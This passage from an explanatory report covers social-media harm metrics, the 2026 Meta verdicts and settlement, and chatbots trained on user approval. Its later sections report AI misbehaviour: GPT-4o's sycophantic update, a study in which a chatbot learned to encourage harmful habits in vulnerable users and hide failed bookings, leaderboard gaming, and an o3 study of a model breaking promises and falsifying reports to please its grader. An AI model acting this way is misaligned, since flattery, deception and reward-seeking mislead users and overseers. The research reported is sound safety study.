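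In that calculation, the bullying is spread evenly. A thousand such teenagers would have 700,000 views a week between them, including 350 of bullying. If ten of the teenagers had all 350, at 35 each, only 1% would have seen any bullying, but those ten would have had a very bad week. Prevalence would be 0.05% in both cases, so a company that knows only the prevalence can't tell which is happening.

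Prevalence can also fall without anybody being safer. If the thousand teenagers doubled their viewing and all the extra posts were harmless, they would still see 350 bullying posts a week, but prevalence would halve to 0.025%. A company that increased the time people spent on its platform could therefore report a lower rate of harm.

Some of the gap arises because the two measures cover different things. An unwanted sexual advance may come in a private message, which a count of post views would miss. A teenager can also feel worse about herself after seeing a friend's holiday photos, which break no rule. The survey is imperfect too, because it relies on teenagers' memories and their own ideas of what counts as bullying, and it counts someone who saw one nasty remark the same as someone who was bullied all week.

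Arturo Béjar told Meta's leaders about this gap. He was an engineering director at Facebook from 2009 to 2015 and advised Instagram on well-being from 2019 to 2021. He was the states' first witness in Oakland. The court saw his email to Chris Cox, Meta's chief product officer, which contrasted the prevalence Meta reported with the harm users described in his research. He wrote that young people "were experiencing harm at extraordinarily high rates".

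Béjar also testified that Meta "is incredible at taking a metric and reducing it". If he is right, the choice of metric largely determines which harms get attention. A team told to lower prevalence will get better at finding posts that break the rules, but working on sexual advances in messages won't improve its metric. Béjar is a committed critic and has testified against Meta in three trials. Meta tried to have him barred from the Oakland trial because of deleted Signal messages, but the judge refused. The survey percentages come from an internal document, so they don't depend on his testimony.

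The two sides also drew opposite conclusions from a survey of how teenagers felt after using the apps. The states pointed to the one in five who felt worse, and Meta to the 41% who felt positive. The difference is about 20 points in Meta's favour. A product team could reasonably use it to judge the effect on the average teenager, but it doesn't measure how badly those who felt worse were doing.

### The dispute over cause

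None of these surveys shows that Instagram made anyone ill. Unhappy teenagers may spend more time on their phones, and trouble at home may cause both the unhappiness and the phone use. Zuckerberg testified that the "existing body of scientific work has not shown" that social media causes worse mental health in young people. Meta's lawyer in Oakland, Paul Schmidt, said there was "no dispute" that some users struggle, but argued that research shows no clear link between teenagers' use and lower well-being.

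Lanier answered with another internal document, which referred to "known negative effects" of more screen time, including disrupted sleep and long-term effects on thinking. The phrase is good evidence that some of Meta's staff believed in these effects, but weaker evidence that they were right, because employees can repeat a common view without having tested it.

Researchers outside Meta disagree about how much is known. Sophia Choukas-Bradley, a psychologist at the University of Pittsburgh, says that features such as autoplay, infinite scroll and recommendations have played a very important part in adolescents' problematic use, and so in mental health problems. Sonia Livingstone of the London School of Economics says it is unclear which features do the most harm, though there is ample evidence that vulnerable children are more susceptible to them. She adds that the evidence will look weaker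 when researchers test each feature separately, because it is the combination that matters. Both spoke to Huamani and Schuettler (2026) for *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*. A company's A/B tests have the same limitation, because they usually change one thing at a time.

The Los Angeles jury also had a narrower question to answer than scientists do, because it was deciding about one woman, known as Kaley. Her highest recorded use of Instagram was 16 hours in a day, according to her lawyer. Meta and Google blamed her difficulties mainly on her home life, and noted that years of medical records mentioned social media only once. A verdict in her favour doesn't establish how Instagram affects the average teenager, since the app could have harmed her even if its average effect were close to zero.

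Better evidence would come from experiments that change Instagram for randomly chosen teenagers and then measure their sleep and mood. Meta could run these experiments. In August 2026 it announced an independent research foundation that would receive Meta's data on users who consent, but PPC Land (2026) found no mention of the foundation in the signed settlement or the judgment.

### The verdicts of March and the New Mexico order

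Four American decisions in 2026 account for most of the money and nearly all of the new rules:

| Date | Decision | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 24 March | A New Mexico jury finds that Meta broke the state's consumer law | $375 million |
| 25 March | A Los Angeles jury finds Meta and YouTube negligent | $6 million |
| 6 August | A New Mexico judge orders Meta to help repair the harm | $567 million |
| 26 August | A federal judge approves Meta's settlement with the states | $12.1 to $17.1 billion |

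Because Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what other people post, the plaintiffs sued over design. New Mexico chose to sue Meta over its own conduct in "designing and maintaining its products" rather than as a publisher, according to a presentation by the New Mexico Department of Justice. In April the highest court in Massachusetts also ruled that Section 230 does not bar a state's claims about design.

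The New Mexico jury counted 75,000 violations and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each. It found that Meta had knowingly harmed children's mental health and had concealed what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms. The Los Angeles jury awarded its $6 million to Kaley alone. Her case was a test for thousands of others, so the verdict mattered more as a guide to what later juries might do than for the amount awarded.

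In May Judge Bryan Biedscheid heard the second part of the New Mexico case without a jury, to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, according to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). He ruled that it had, and found that its platforms are "a significant contributing cause" of the state's teenage mental health crisis, as quoted by Tech Policy Press. He compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to their pollution. The court ordered Meta to pay $567 million. Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026) reports that $420 million will pay for treatment, and the rest for prevention, screening and other costs over five years.

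Biedscheid also ordered changes to the apps for under-18s in New Mexico. He limited their use to 90 hours a month, required warnings and restrictions on AI chatbots, and told Meta to hide like counts unless a parent chooses otherwise. Meta may not recommend a child's account to an adult, and adults who aren't connected to a child may not message that child. The order sets no deadline for these measures, and Meta has said it will appeal.

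The 90-hour monthly limit averages three hours a day, nearly four times the 46 minutes in Instagram's milestone for all users. Because the limit is monthly, someone could spend 16 hours on the app on each of five days and still have 10 hours left for the rest of the month.

PPC Land (2026) reports that Biedscheid refused New Mexico's request to make Meta redesign its recommendation algorithms. He also did not restrict autoplay or infinite scroll. According to Huamani and Schuettler, he reasoned that other platforms use the same features, so restricting only Meta's would put it at a disadvantage to its competitors. The Piñon Post's *NM judge slaps Meta with $567M child safety fund* (2026) adds that he thought an order to change the algorithms could conflict with Section 230 and the First Amendment, which protects free speech. KANW (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez,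 called the judgment "historic" but complained that decades-old laws limit what his office can do to protect children online.

### The settlement with the states

The Oakland trial began on 18 August and was due to last about six weeks. It ended after eight days, before Zuckerberg testified. Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories without admitting wrongdoing, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers entered the judgment on 26 August, the day the parties asked for it.

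The states will receive about $12.1 billion over ten years, and up to another $5 billion if Snap, TikTok and YouTube accept similar rules and the richest of them pay comparable sums. Meta (2026) announced a total of about $18 billion. The difference probably comes from Texas, which Meta includes but which settled separately for more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use*. Jackson (2026) notes in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that the cost to Meta is about three months' profit.

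Teenagers in the participating states will by default be limited to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined. The apps will block everything except messaging from midnight to 6 a.m. They will send no push notifications from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours, with a few exceptions. Only a parent can loosen the time limit or the night block. The apps will interrupt teenagers after 60 and 90 minutes of use in a day, and show a notice after every 15 minutes of continuous use. They will also hide like counts by default and block filters that imitate cosmetic surgery.

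If the three rival companies accept similar obligations, the limit will fall to one hour per app and two hours across Meta's apps, and the night block will run from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. Unlike the Chinese app's sleep reminders, which led to more late-night viewing, a block doesn't depend on how viewers or the recommender respond to a message.

The settlement sets new numerical rules for Meta, and some are easy to satisfy in ways that don't help teenagers. Videos of at least 22 minutes don't count towards the two hours, presumably because a documentary seems better for a teenager than many short clips. PPC Land points out that this gives Meta an incentive to steer teenagers towards long videos. The agreement forbids some workarounds, such as padding a short clip with silence to reach 22 minutes or suggesting long videos to someone who has just run out of time.

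Meta must also set up its processes to answer 90% of teenagers' reports of harmful content in English or Spanish within six hours. Hospitals in England met a four-hour target partly by keeping patients in ambulances, and a moderation team could meet this one by quickly rejecting difficult reports. The auditor will need to check the quality of the answers as well as their speed.

The rules take effect in stages. The pauses and the option of a chronological feed are due in late December 2026, the other main product changes in late February 2027, and the new age checks in August 2027. An independent auditor will report on them for five years. Most of the terms last ten years, but the daily limit and night block end after five unless the rivals join.

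Individuals and school districts can still sue. In late October Meta settled with both teenage plaintiffs in the second Los Angeles trial, leaving Snap as the only defendant, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The same month a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for misleading Facebook users about privacy and its handling of hate speech. That penalty doesn't concern the design of teenagers' feeds, and Meta said it would appeal.

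### SB 976 and the European findings

California's SB 976, passed in 2024, regulates the feed more directly by barring platforms from giving minors a feed based on data about them unless a parent agrees. Without that agreement, Meta could still show a 14-year-old posts from accounts she follows or posts popular with everyone, but it couldn't choose them based on what she had lingered over the day before.

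Meta sued in November 2025, arguing that the limits on personalised feeds violate the First Amendment (Meta, 2025). PPC Land reports that Meta and TikTok lost a case on 5 August 2026, when a federal judge ruled that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech. PPC Land says the ruling was about California's "age-appropriate design law", which is the usual name for a different statute. The ruling was probably about SB 976, because the companies and the issue match their challenge to that law.

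Another part of SB 976 would have required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default, but the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit blocked it in 2025. The court held that hiding the counts "is not the least restrictive way" to protect minors' mental health. So California may be able to restrict the personalised feed, which seems the larger intrusion, but for now it can't require Meta to hide like counts.

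The European Commission has reached preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta under the Digital Services Act. In February 2026 it found that TikTok's addictive design broke the law, and suggested that TikTok would need to disable infinite scroll over time, introduce effective breaks and adapt its recommender. On 29 April it found that Instagram and Facebook had failed to keep out children under 13. On 10 July it issued findings on the addictive design of both apps, naming infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and personalised recommendations. The companies can contest the findings before the Commission decides whether to fine them.

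### Do any of these rules change the target?

A rule can restrict the data a feed uses, the target it is optimised for, the interface around it, or the hours when people can use it.

| What the rule acts on | Measures |
|---|---|
| Data | SB 976's limit on personalised feeds; the settlement's ban on using retained data about under-13s to tune algorithms |
| Target | None in the United States; possible in a final European decision |
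| Interface | Hidden like counts, warnings, pauses, an autoplay switch, a ban on cosmetic filters |
| Hours of use | Two hours a day, 90 hours a month, the night block |

None of the American measures changes what the personalised feed is trained to maximise. The settlement's chronological feed has no target, but it replaces the personalised home feed only for teenagers who choose it or whose parents choose it for them.

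A few rules limit what the ranking may show. One is New Mexico's ban on recommending children's accounts to adults. The settlement also commits Meta to interrupting repeated exposure to posts that are harmless individually but may be harmful in large numbers, such as those about weight loss or muscular bodies. Meta says it already does this on Instagram. Within these limits, the recommender still selects whatever scores best.

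SB 976 comes closer, because a system with no data on a person can't be tuned to that person's weaknesses. But it still lets platforms optimise for engagement. A platform could show every minor in California the same list of posts, chosen for their engagement among people in general. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that showing everyone the most popular titles would reduce Netflix's engagement by only 12%, though social media may depend more heavily on personal data.

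Limits on hours can still weaken the incentive behind the target. Suppose three teenagers want to spend 40, 100 and 200 minutes a day on Instagram, and a new version of the feed makes each want to spend 15% more.

| Time wanted before | Time wanted after | Time allowed before | Time allowed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 46 | 40 | 46 |
| 100 | 115 | 100 | 115 |
| 200 | 230 | 120 | 120 |
| **340** | **391** | **260** | **281** |

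Meta gains 51 minutes a day from the new feed without a limit, but only 21 with a two-hour limit, and all 21 come from the two lighter users. A team that ranks versions by minutes of use would still release the new feed, and could also try to show more advertisements per minute.

The two-hour limit cuts the heaviest user's time the most, by 80 minutes under the old feed and 110 under the new one. That could matter more than any change to the ranking if harm rises steeply with hours of use. But two hours is still plenty of time for teenagers to be harmed if the harm comes mainly from what they see or who contacts them.

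The European Commission's case is the most likely to change what the platform optimises for, because the Commission names the recommender as part of the problem. But a company could "adapt" its recommender in many ways, such as adding a penalty for late-night viewing, giving more weight to survey answers, or offering a second feed that hardly anyone uses. Regulators would need access to the ranking formula and the company's experiments to tell whether it had made a real change.

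### Objections on free-speech grounds

Jeff Kosseff, a legal fellow at The Future of Free Speech, thinks the states used the settlement to avoid constitutional limits. In *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal* (2026), he calls this "jawboning", in which officials pressure a company to restrict speech they couldn't lawfully restrict themselves. Hidden like counts are his clearest example, because the Ninth Circuit had blocked California from requiring them. He also doubts that Meta agreed freely, because it had warned that it could face liability of up to $1.4 trillion.

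That sum was Meta's calculation of the theoretical maximum. The states put the realistic figure at around $200 billion, according to The Next Web. That is more than eleven times the most Meta will pay under the main settlement, so Kosseff's point about pressure still holds. His remedy is less clear. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Jackson that a settlement is a consensual agreement, and that even users whose speech it restricts may have no way to challenge it.

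Age checks worry free-speech groups most, because Meta can't treat teenagers differently without estimating everyone's age. The digital-rights organisation EFF (2026) argues that these checks threaten adults' anonymity and privacy too. It also objects that parents who supervise an account will learn whom their child follows and messages. The settlement lets states enforce Meta's existing content rules for teenagers, and EFF fears that officials will use this power against posts on sexuality or reproductive health. Meta has used the same rules to remove information about abortion pills.

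EFF also points out that the settlement limits how often an outside company's age check can mistake teenagers for adults, but not how often it can mistake adults for teenagers. When Meta uses such a check, it may misclassify no more than 3% of 13- to 15-year-olds and 10% of 16- and 17-year-olds as adults. A check that classed every user as a teenager would meet both limits. Meta has a commercial reason not to go that far, since it would lose adults' time as well, but the rule still encourages it to treat adults as children when their age is in doubt, though those adults can appeal.

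### Objections that the terms are too weak

Privacy advocates share this worry about data but reach a different conclusion. *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026), by the American privacy group EPIC, argues that Meta may still use behavioural data to work out how to keep people on the app, so the system that causes the harm "remains substantially intact". EPIC would by default limit every user's feed to data reflecting their express preferences, and let adults opt in to a feed based on their behaviour. This would also restrict data, but it would remove the clicks and pauses that an engagement model learns from.

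Mariana Olaizola Rosenblat of New York University called the optional chronological feed "a major missed opportunity", because few people change their default settings. In the 2020 experiment by Guess and colleagues, a chronological feed cut time on Instagram by about 10%. If 5% of teenagers chose it and responded in the same way, teenagers' total time on Instagram would fall by only 0.5%. She doesn't want to make it the default either, because users dislike chronological feeds and may be no better served by them. In the same experiment, the chronological feed showed people more content from untrustworthy sources, which gives her second reason some support. She would rather let people choose the topics and accounts that the system uses to build their feed.

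In *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), Meetali Jain of Tech Justice Law said the settlement relies too much on parental controls and doesn't confront the default algorithms that keep children on the platforms. Jennifer King of Stanford pointed out that infinite scroll stays. Béjar said parents shouldn't take the settlement as an "all clear".

Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute welcomed the auditor but expects the full reports to stay confidential. The auditor must publish a summary of each report, without Meta's proprietary data. These summaries of compliance may not help much in finding out whether the two-hour limit improved teenagers' sleep or whether the 2021 survey figures have fallen, because Meta could comply with every term without answering either question.

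### Meta's objection

Meta accepts the settlement but says it will work only if other companies follow, because "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". Meta's announcement gives no figures for how much of their time would move. If Instagram shuts a teenager out at midnight and she opens TikTok instead, she may stay awake just as late. A limit that covered every app would prevent her from switching to another one.

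Meta also has a commercial reason to make this argument, since it would lose teenagers' time to its competitors under a rule that bound only Meta. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told Bansal and Hendrix that Meta is trying to push the whole industry towards strict age checks and controls, and added, "It might work." The states now have a financial reason to help, because they lose the extra $5 billion if the rivals never sign up. Meta's public appeal names only TikTok and YouTube, but under the settlement Snap has to join as well.

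## Chatbots trained on users' approval

A feed chooses among posts that other people wrote, and Facebook's publishers had to work out which posts earned the most points. A chatbot writes its own answers, and training it on people's approval adjusts it towards answers that score well. Its answers may therefore already suit the metric before the public sees them.

### How ratings become a score

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large body of writing, and then to imitate examples of good answers. To improve it further, a developer needs a way to score new answers. In the usual method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from these choices to give any answer a single number. A standard formula turns the gap between two numbers into a prediction:

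P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

If A scores one point more than B, the reward model predicts that 73% of people will prefer A. If A scores two points more, it predicts 88%.

The chatbot then answers many questions, the reward model scores the answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score highly more likely. People never read most of these answers, so the chatbot is trained on a prediction of how people would judge them. Those judgements are themselves a proxy for the quality of the answers. A simpler method, called best-of-n, leaves the chatbot unchanged. The chatbot writes n answers to each question, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score.

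Both methods search for whatever scores highest, including answers that the reward model overrates.

### Quality rises, then falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton, researchers at OpenAI, measured how much this matters. Paying people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead. They used it to pick the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models to predict those choices. They then optimised versions of GPT-3, an early language model, against the small reward models and checked the resulting answers with the large one.

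At first the small and large models' scores rose together. Then the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score, which represented true quality, fell. For best-of-n, true quality R followed the formula

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it followed

R = d(α − β log d).

Here d is the distance between the optimised answers and the original model's answers, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The constant α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain.

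Suppose α is 1, β is 0.25, and the small reward model's score rises by 1.2 points for each unit of distance. In best-of-n, the number of answers, n, determines the distance, d, through the formula d² = log n − (n − 1)/n, where log is the natural logarithm.

| Answers per question | Distance d | Reward model's score | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.18 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 2.3 | 1.00 |
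| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.8 | 0.66 |

Quality peaks at a distance of α/2β = 2, which corresponds to choosing from about 150 answers per question. Choosing from 60,000 answers gives a worse result than choosing from ten, but a developer who could see only the reward model's score would think the result from 60,000 was the best yet.

These constants are invented, but the shape of the curve is well supported. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data on up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more comparisons gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, but in this experiment it had the same effect as stopping training early.

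Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall, because it wouldn't make higher-scoring answers worse, as the first section showed. So either the reward model's errors had a different distribution, or another of the four kinds of Goodhart failure was involved.

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the chatbot directly on people's choices. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too, and that the reinforcement-learning formula fits them well. Correcting for their tendency to produce long answers didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found no explicit law for the effect of more preference data, so developers can't use their formula to work out how many more ratings to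 buy. The 2022 and 2024 experiments also used a model to judge true quality, so they don't show where quality would peak if real people judged it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had this kind of problem with ChatGPT when 500 million people were using it each week. On 25 April 2025 the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Three days later it began withdrawing the update because the new version was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. The new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

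In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. On 2 May it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains that OpenAI combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight of each signal affects how the chatbot behaves, much as the weights on likes and replies affect a feed.

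The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and fresh data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

Changes that look harmless one at a time can add up. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.20 points higher than a flattering one on the main signal, but the flattering answer scores 0.40 points higher on users' liking. A change that gives users' liking a weight of 0.3 cuts the candid answer's lead by 0.12, to 0.08. A second change of the same size puts the flattering answer 0.04 ahead, even though the candid answer would still win if either change were tested alone.

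OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't catch the problem, and none of them measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time and its published rules for the model discouraged it. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but several were more worried about its tone and style and did not specifically flag sycophancy. OpenAI gave the users' results more weight than the testers' doubts, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

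Late on the Sunday after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, let some volunteers try updates early, and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also said it would block a release over a model's personality, honesty or reliability even when the A/B results were good.

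This last promise is the most important because it lets staff overrule the metric. OpenAI also promised, in its first account, to give more weight to long-term satisfaction, but it did not say it would stop using thumbs-up data. The company called its explanation an "early assessment", and neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs-up signal. That signal probably contributed to the flattery, but we don't know how much.

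### How return visits weighed in the decision

OpenAI's longer account lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure, but does not say what they showed. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. They report that by April 2025, the rate at which people came back to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for the team behind it.

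Staff had made many versions of the update and tested a handful on users. Four employees said that users preferred the answers of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and praised people extravagantly, but the company released it anyway. Teams that later looked for the cause concluded that the training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

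Retention was also higher for the version with the better ratings, so it did not correct them. Unlike clickbait, flattery may bring many users back, at least for the length of an A/B test. The users who complained publicly after the release may not have been typical, or people may take a while to tire of flattery.

The withdrawal didn't fully solve the problem either. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic, and that version was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show how serious the consequences may be, but not how often ChatGPT causes such a crisis or how many would have happened without it.

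In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 its default model. It flattered people less, and a team that included Stanford psychiatrists found it better at detecting mental health problems. But some users found it cold and said they felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

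When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o on 13 February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). If the percentage refers to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had in late 2025, that is about 800,000 people. They wanted the model in that they chose to use it, and some protested and asked to keep it. But that doesn't show it was good for them, for the same reasons that people's choices on social media can conflict with what they want on reflection.

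### Training a chatbot to treat a few users differently

The A/B test of GPT-4o measured averages, which can hide serious harm to a small group. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed how training on users' feedback could produce such harm. They started with a safety-trained version of Llama 3, Meta's freely available language model. Other language models played the users and rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers trained the chatbot on the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up examples and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples, then repeated the process with the new version.

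They used four settings:

| Setting | What earned good ratings | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Supporting a harmful habit the user wanted to continue | Encourage drug use, theft or violence |
| Booking a ticket | Not mentioning that the booking had failed | Report a successful booking, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user making that choice and enjoying it | Leave out the bad consequences |
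| Political questions | Agreeing with the user | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. But all the simulated users in these experiments rewarded it, which is unrealistic, especially for the therapy conversations. The researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixed population, in which most users gave better ratings to sound advice and a minority rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful habits. Even when that minority was 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from the background information it received, and encouraged those habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

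To see why this raises ratings, suppose ordinary users give sound advice an 8 and harmful encouragement a 2, while easily influenced users give them a 3 and a 9.

| How the chatbot behaves | Average rating if 2% are easily influenced |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 7.90 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 |
| Encouragement for the 2% only | 8.02 |

Targeting raises the average by only 0.12 points, but training that maximises the average will still reinforce it. An A/B test would show slightly happier users and no complaints from the other 98%.

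Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also failed to detect the problem. When 2% of users were easily influenced, the trained model scored no worse than the original. Adding ordinary safety examples didn't help much, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. But it did improve the model's scores on those tests, which could have given a developer false confidence.

Williams and colleagues also removed from the training data any conversations that another language model judged harmful. This often helped. But in the booking setting, the chatbot switched from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded to discouraging people from booking, which is harder to detect.

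The experiment shows that this can happen, but not how often it does in commercial chatbots. No real person took part, the booking tool always failed, and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. In the main experiment, the background notes implied whether each user was gullible, though the result held without such an obvious clue. Larger models of up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly, but these were still much smaller than the leading commercial ones.

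### Leaderboards built on votes

Users' ratings also affect which chatbots look best to the public. On the website Chatbot Arena, people ask a question, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. The site turns the votes into a ranking, which gives developers a reason to optimise for winning them.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes several advantages for large developers. A few could test many versions privately and withdraw scores they didn't like. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models. If all 27 had been equally good and each score had a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average. In practice some versions would also have been better at winning votes, so private testing would reward both luck and skill at pleasing voters.

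Developers also received unequal amounts of data from the site. The study estimated that Google received 19.2% of it and OpenAI 20.4%. It found that training on even a limited amount of additional data could improve a model's performance by up to 112% on ArenaHard, a test made from the same kind of questions. Some of that improvement may help people who ask such questions, but the study concluded that developers were fitting their models to the Arena rather than improving general quality.

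Votes have the same weakness as thumbs-up ratings, because a voter can easily tell which answer is friendlier or better laid out but may not know which one is correct. Fixing private testing and unequal data would make the ranking fairer but would not remove this problem.

### When a program does the grading

Developers now train many models on tasks that a program can grade, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. This avoids the flattery problem, because flattery doesn't affect the program's grade. But a model can still learn to produce whatever scores well, even when its developers want something else.

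Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested this on o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason through problems. The researchers came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception. They took snapshots of the model from early to late in one training run that had no safety training. A model that follows its grader normally behaves like one that follows its developers, because the grader usually rewards what the developers want. To tell the two apart, the researchers further trained copies of each snapshot on thousands of invented documents.

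Some copies got documents saying that the grader rewards finishing a task at all costs while OpenAI's leaders want honesty. Others got the reverse. All the copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool they needed to finish. The table shows how often they broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
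|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late snapshot was therefore much more sensitive to what its grader supposedly wanted. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result. The researchers also tested neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. Over the training run, the snapshots increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users and developers. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers that did not involve the grader, the results changed much less.

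This sensitivity is harder to fix than a habit of flattery. A model that behaves honestly because the grader appears to reward honesty will pass an honesty test but may behave differently elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour could teach such a model only what graders reward.

The evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and the snapshots were not the version of o3 that OpenAI released. Training on invented documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. The researchers checked several other explanations for the trend, including that later snapshots absorbed the documents better, but none fully accounted for it.

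### How much leading chatbots flatter people

In March 2026 the journal Science published a study of 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford gave the models questions from people seeking advice and compared their answers with human ones. People approved of the asker's actions in 39% of cases. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, reports that the models approved 49 percentage points more often, or in about 88% of cases. English-language reports gave the difference as "49%" more often, which would mean about 58% of cases. The other figures support Lee's reading, because the highest-scoring model approved in 94% of cases, 55 points above the human average.

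The researchers also tested the models on about 2,000 posts from an online forum where most commenters thought the poster was in the wrong. The models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. The majority of commenters may sometimes be mistaken, but they are unlikely to be wrong about half the time.

In experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up. They also trusted that chatbot more and were keener to use it again, which helps to explain how HH could win an A/B test. This is worrying for any developer that relies on ratings or return visits, since both would favour the version that made people less willing to apologise. But the study measured what people said they intended after one conversation, not how often they came back or whether their relationships suffered, and it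 doesn't cover models released since March.

According to PPC Land, Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, which found that the chatbot told people "yes" about ten times as often as "no". The imbalance could reflect flattery, but it is a crude measure because people may also ask many questions to which the right answer is yes.

### The states' lawsuits

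On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. Florida had sued in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the October suits mainly allege that OpenAI described ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful. The states say the chatbot gave dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

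The suits also claim that OpenAI was trying to increase engagement and make users dependent, citing as evidence the sycophancy of some of its models and the way they imitate human emotion. The reporting on HH partly supports this, because it shows that OpenAI considered return visits and released a version that its own staff thought too flattering. It doesn't show that anyone set out to make ChatGPT flattering. OpenAI says the flattery was a side effect of combining several changes, and it withdrew the update within days. The consumer-protection claims may not depend on OpenAI's intent, since a company can mislead people about a product's safety whatever its reasons for the design.

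Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award penalties and damages. Some also want limits on developing AI models that improve themselves, unless OpenAI can show that the models share human values.

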